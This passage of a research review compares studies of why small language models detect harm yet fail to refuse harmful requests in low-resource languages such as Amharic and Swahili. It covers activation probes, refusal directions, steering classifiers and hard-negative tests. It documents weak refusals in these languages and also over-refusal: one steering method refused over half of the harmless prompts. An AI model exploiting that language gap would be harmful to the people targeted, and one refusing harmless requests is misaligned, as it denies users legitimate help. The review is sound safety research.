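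Next, the team added the refusal direction to the activations in increasing amounts. This restored many refusals, though low-resource languages needed more of it than high-resource ones to reach their highest refusal rate. The models could therefore still refuse in these languages when the signal was strong enough. But adding a refusal direction can make a model refuse harmless requests too, so only the AUC results, not the restored refusals, are evidence of whether the models had detected the harm.

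The direction may also mix harm with refusal. In the high-resource languages, the models refused about 88% of the harmful prompts and about 1% of the harmless ones. The difference between the average harmful and harmless prompt was therefore almost the same as the difference between the average refused and answered prompt. A Swahili request may score low partly because the model was not going to refuse it, in which case the score would not explain the missing refusal.

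### Resetting the threshold with a few examples

If the scores are mainly too low, a few examples in each language should be enough to find a better threshold. To test this, Aziz and colleagues trained a small classifier on activations from the high-resource languages, using ten related harmfulness directions instead of one. They then adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from the target language. Without changing any weights, the system adds the harmfulness direction to the model's activations when the classifier labels a prompt harmful, and removes the direction otherwise.

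They measured success by selectivity:

selectivity = refusal rate for harmful prompts − refusal rate for harmless prompts

A model that refuses everything or nothing has a selectivity of 0. The table shows the average selectivity, in percentage points, across the six low-resource languages. CAST and AdaSteer are earlier methods that also change activations, and here they used the same training data and the same 32 examples per class.

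| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 15.3 | 60.1 | 26.6 | 34.0 |
| Classifier, high-resource data only | 38.6 | 75.6 | 19.0 | 44.4 |
| Classifier, with 32 examples per class | 42.4 | 79.6 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
| CAST | 15.4 | 63.0 | 22.5 | 33.6 |
| AdaSteer | 11.3 | 7.8 | 1.3 | 6.8 |

The adjusted classifier raised average selectivity to 54.5, which is 20.5 points higher than the unchanged models. It raised refusals of harmful prompts from 43.9% to 67.2%, and refusals of harmless ones from 9.9% to 12.7%. The unchanged models are a more useful baseline than CAST, which scored no better than they did (33.6), or AdaSteer, which scored 6.8 because it made the models refuse 52.8% of the harmless prompts.

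Most of the improvement in Qwen and Gemma came without examples from the target language. The 32 examples per class added only about four points in each. In Llama, the classifier made selectivity worse until the team added those examples, which raised it by 22.5 points. Llama's result is closest to what the data explanation predicts, although the examples only adjusted a signal the model had learned elsewhere.

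### Requests the models still answered

About a third of the harmful prompts still got no refusal. The team checked whether the classifier had wrongly labelled each of these prompts harmless, or had labelled it harmful but the added direction had failed to produce a refusal. Classifier errors accounted for 93.7% of these failures in Gemma, about half in Llama and 32.2% in Qwen.

Qwen's results in Amharic are the most extreme. The classifier flagged 83.6% of the harmful prompts, but Qwen still didn't refuse 52.1% of all the harmful prompts after the system added the direction. A simple threshold can't explain these cases unless the added amount was too small. Perhaps some later step that turns the signal into a refusal works badly in Amharic.

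Qwen may also have been too weak in Amharic to write a clear refusal. The automatic judge, GPT-4o-mini, was instructed to count garbled or irrelevant answers as non-refusals, so some of these non-refusals may have been nonsense. On a multilingual version of MMLU, the three unchanged models scored between 23.0% and 34.5% in four of the low-resource languages, and Qwen scored 26.2% in Amharic, about what guessing would give. The team reports that its method preserved these scores, but the models showed little ability in these languages to begin with.

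The judge, GPT-4o-mini, also counted too many answers as refusals. In 600 answers from low-resource languages, it found 146 refusals where human annotators found 127, although they agreed on 92.5% of the answers. Its figures for Llama in some other languages are even less certain. It classified 50.5% of Llama's answers to harmful Korean prompts as refusals, while PolyGuard, a classifier built for multilingual safety, classified 95.6% as refusals. A third judge, Qwen3Guard, agreed fairly closely with GPT-4o-mini on harmful prompts in the four low-resource languages it covered, so the large gap in those languages probably isn't an artefact of the judge.

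All three models are small (7 to 9 billion parameters), and newer or larger ones may behave differently. A high AUC in Khmer shows that researchers can read information about harm from a model's activations in that language, but the model may not use that information when it responds.

### Measuring detection and refusal separately

Researchers can measure whether a model recognizes harm separately from whether it refuses. Jiachen Zhao and colleagues found in 2025 that models represent harmfulness and refusal along different directions, so a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026), from the California Institute of Technology, extended this approach to 18 languages, testing Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B.

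The researchers paired each of 385 harmful prompts with a harmless version of about the same length and structure. For example, a request for a letter inciting violence became a request for a letter encouraging peace. For each language, they trained classifiers to recognize harmful prompts from the model's activations. They also computed a refusal direction from the difference between the model's activations on English prompts it refused and on those it answered.

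Ifebi and colleagues sorted the languages into four tiers of their own. In the top three, which include Hindi, Turkish and Swahili, the classifiers had an AUC of at least 0.85 from the early layers onward. But in the third tier, the models often answered harmful requests. They call this failure "subthreshold activation", meaning that the model represents the harm but the signal along the refusal direction is too weak to trigger a refusal.

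In the lowest tier, recognition of harm itself got worse. In Yoruba and Zulu, the AUC fell towards chance in the late layers. Harmful and harmless requests in this tier, and in Swahili, had almost the same scores along the main refusal direction.

The team also compared the directions that the harm classifiers used in different languages. These were 40 to 65 degrees from the English direction for the languages with the most data, and 85 to 90 degrees from it for the lowest tier. The figures probably exaggerate the differences, because many different directions can work for a classifier trained on only 770 prompts, each represented by thousands of numbers. Wang and colleagues compared averages instead and found roughly parallel directions in well-resourced languages.

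Ifebi and colleagues classified most of the failures as mixed, with both the harm signal and the refusal signal weakened. A few in the lowest tier were failures of detection alone. They found no cases in which the harm signal was adequate but something suppressed the refusal. So recognition and refusal seem to weaken together, and the team's emphasis on subthreshold activation slightly overstates how intact recognition is.

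The relationship between the two signals is also unclear. Across languages, their strengths were positively correlated in Qwen (+0.53) but negatively correlated in Llama (−0.68) and Aya (−0.79). The negative correlations are not what we would expect if a stronger harm signal simply led to a stronger refusal signal. The team describes the link between its internal measurements and the models' behaviour as correlational, because it didn't change activations to test for causation.

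*Decided Upstream, Written Late* found a similar division between detecting harm and refusing in Sarvam-30B. A classifier could identify a text's language almost perfectly at layer 1 and again by layer 18, but was right only 40% of the time at layer 11, where guessing would give 17%. The middle layers therefore contained much less information about language. They also carried a weak harm signal in every language tested, which was stronger in English than in any of the Indian languages. The change that produced the refusal came in later layers, in a direction nearly at right angles to the one that represented harm.

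When the researchers added Sarvam's harm direction at layer 10, the effect faded before it reached the output. Aziz and colleagues, however, restored many refusals by adding a harmfulness direction. The two experiments used different models, but they also used different directions. Aziz and colleagues chose the layer where removing the direction reduced refusals most, so their direction probably contained more of the refusal signal.

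### Harmless requests that look harmful

Aziz and colleagues' evidence that the model recognizes harm depends on how hard the harmful prompts were to tell from the harmless ones. The harmless PolyRefuse prompts are ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset, so a classifier could separate the two sets by alarming words alone, even if the model understood little of the sentence.

Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, tested this possibility at the Birla Institute of Technology and Science in India. They trained classifiers on English activations and tested them on translations into nine languages. The easy test used ordinary Alpaca instructions as the harmless prompts. The hard test used XSTest, whose harmless prompts are worded like harmful ones. The table shows the AUC for some of the languages.

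| Language | Qwen2.5-7B, easy | Qwen2.5-7B, hard | Aya-Expanse-8B, easy | Aya-Expanse-8B, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Chinese | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.997 | 0.974 |
| Arabic | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.994 | 0.965 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 |

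The easy test reproduced Aziz and colleagues' finding, but results on the hard test were much lower in the three low-resource languages. In Amharic, the classifier did barely better than chance. Resetting the threshold can't fix this, because the AUC doesn't depend on a threshold.

To check whether poor translation was a cause, Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English and compared them with the originals. The Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese translations were about equally good by this measure, yet Qwen's AUC fell by 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. Translation quality therefore can't explain most of the difference.

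Another possible explanation is how the models split words into tokens. Qwen used about 8.2 tokens in Telugu for each English word, compared with 1.1 in Chinese, which may make the meaning harder to put together in Telugu. But Qwen needed more than five tokens per English word in both Hindi and Amharic, and the AUC fell by only 0.069 in Hindi, compared with 0.416 in Amharic. The study covered only nine languages, which is too few to separate the effect of token splitting from that of a general lack of training text.

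The hard test may also understate how well the models recognize harm. Balani and Panda applied their English classifier to the hard prompts at layer 23 of Qwen's 28 layers, which worked best in English. Yang and colleagues found that Qwen's representations of translations converged most clearly around layer 19, so some of the loss may come from using the classifier at a layer where the languages have begun to separate again. Ifebi and colleagues trained a classifier in each language and still found an AUC of at least 0.85 in Swahili with closely matched prompts. But their harmless versions often replaced alarming words with pleasant ones, which makes the task easier than XSTest.

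Balani and Panda's description of their data is also inconsistent. They label 200 XSTest prompts as harmful but describe them as safe requests written to resemble unsafe ones. XSTest contains 200 unsafe prompts for comparison, so this is probably a wording mistake. If the description were accurate, the hard test would contain no harmful requests.

### Where the findings conflict

The sharpest disagreement is with *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, by Abigail Oppong, P Sam Sahil and colleagues, which tested Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. In most combinations of language and model, harmful prompts recovered less than 10% of the English refusal direction. Having native speakers rewrite the translated prompts to fit local culture generally changed that share by only a few percentage points, so unnatural translation was not the main cause of the weak signal.

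A model may still recognize harm well when only a small share of the signal is recovered. If harmful Swahili prompts score only slightly above harmless ones on average, but the scores in each group vary even less, the AUC can still be close to 1. Some of the conflict could come from comparing the size of a signal with its reliability.

This can't explain the negative results, though. In Qwen2.5, the share recovered was −1.2% for literal translations into Amharic and −1.1% for Swahili, so the average harmful prompt scored slightly lower than the average harmless one. Such scores would normally give an AUC near or below 0.5, but Aziz and colleagues found values far above chance in both languages. The two teams used different prompts, and Aziz and colleagues derived their direction from ten languages instead of English alone. The disagreement suggests the signal depends heavily on which harmful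 and harmless prompts researchers compare.

In Swahili, Llama recovered about 27% of the English direction, compared with −7.4% for Mistral. So how well harm is recognized in a given language depends on the model. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that larger Qwen models, which know Swahili better, also represent harm in it more clearly.

The evidence for recognition without refusal is strongest in languages that a model knows moderately well. In Hindi, Qwen2.5-7B's activations separated harmful prompts from harmless look-alikes with an AUC of 0.931, but the model refused only 66.3% of harmful Hindi prompts in Aziz and colleagues' test. In Amharic, its activations separated harmful prompts from ordinary instructions but hardly at all from look-alikes. The model probably reacts to alarming Amharic words without understanding most requests well enough to judge them, and resetting the threshold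 would make it refuse many harmless requests that use the same words. In Swahili, its activations separated harmful prompts from look-alikes better than in Amharic but much less well than in Hindi.
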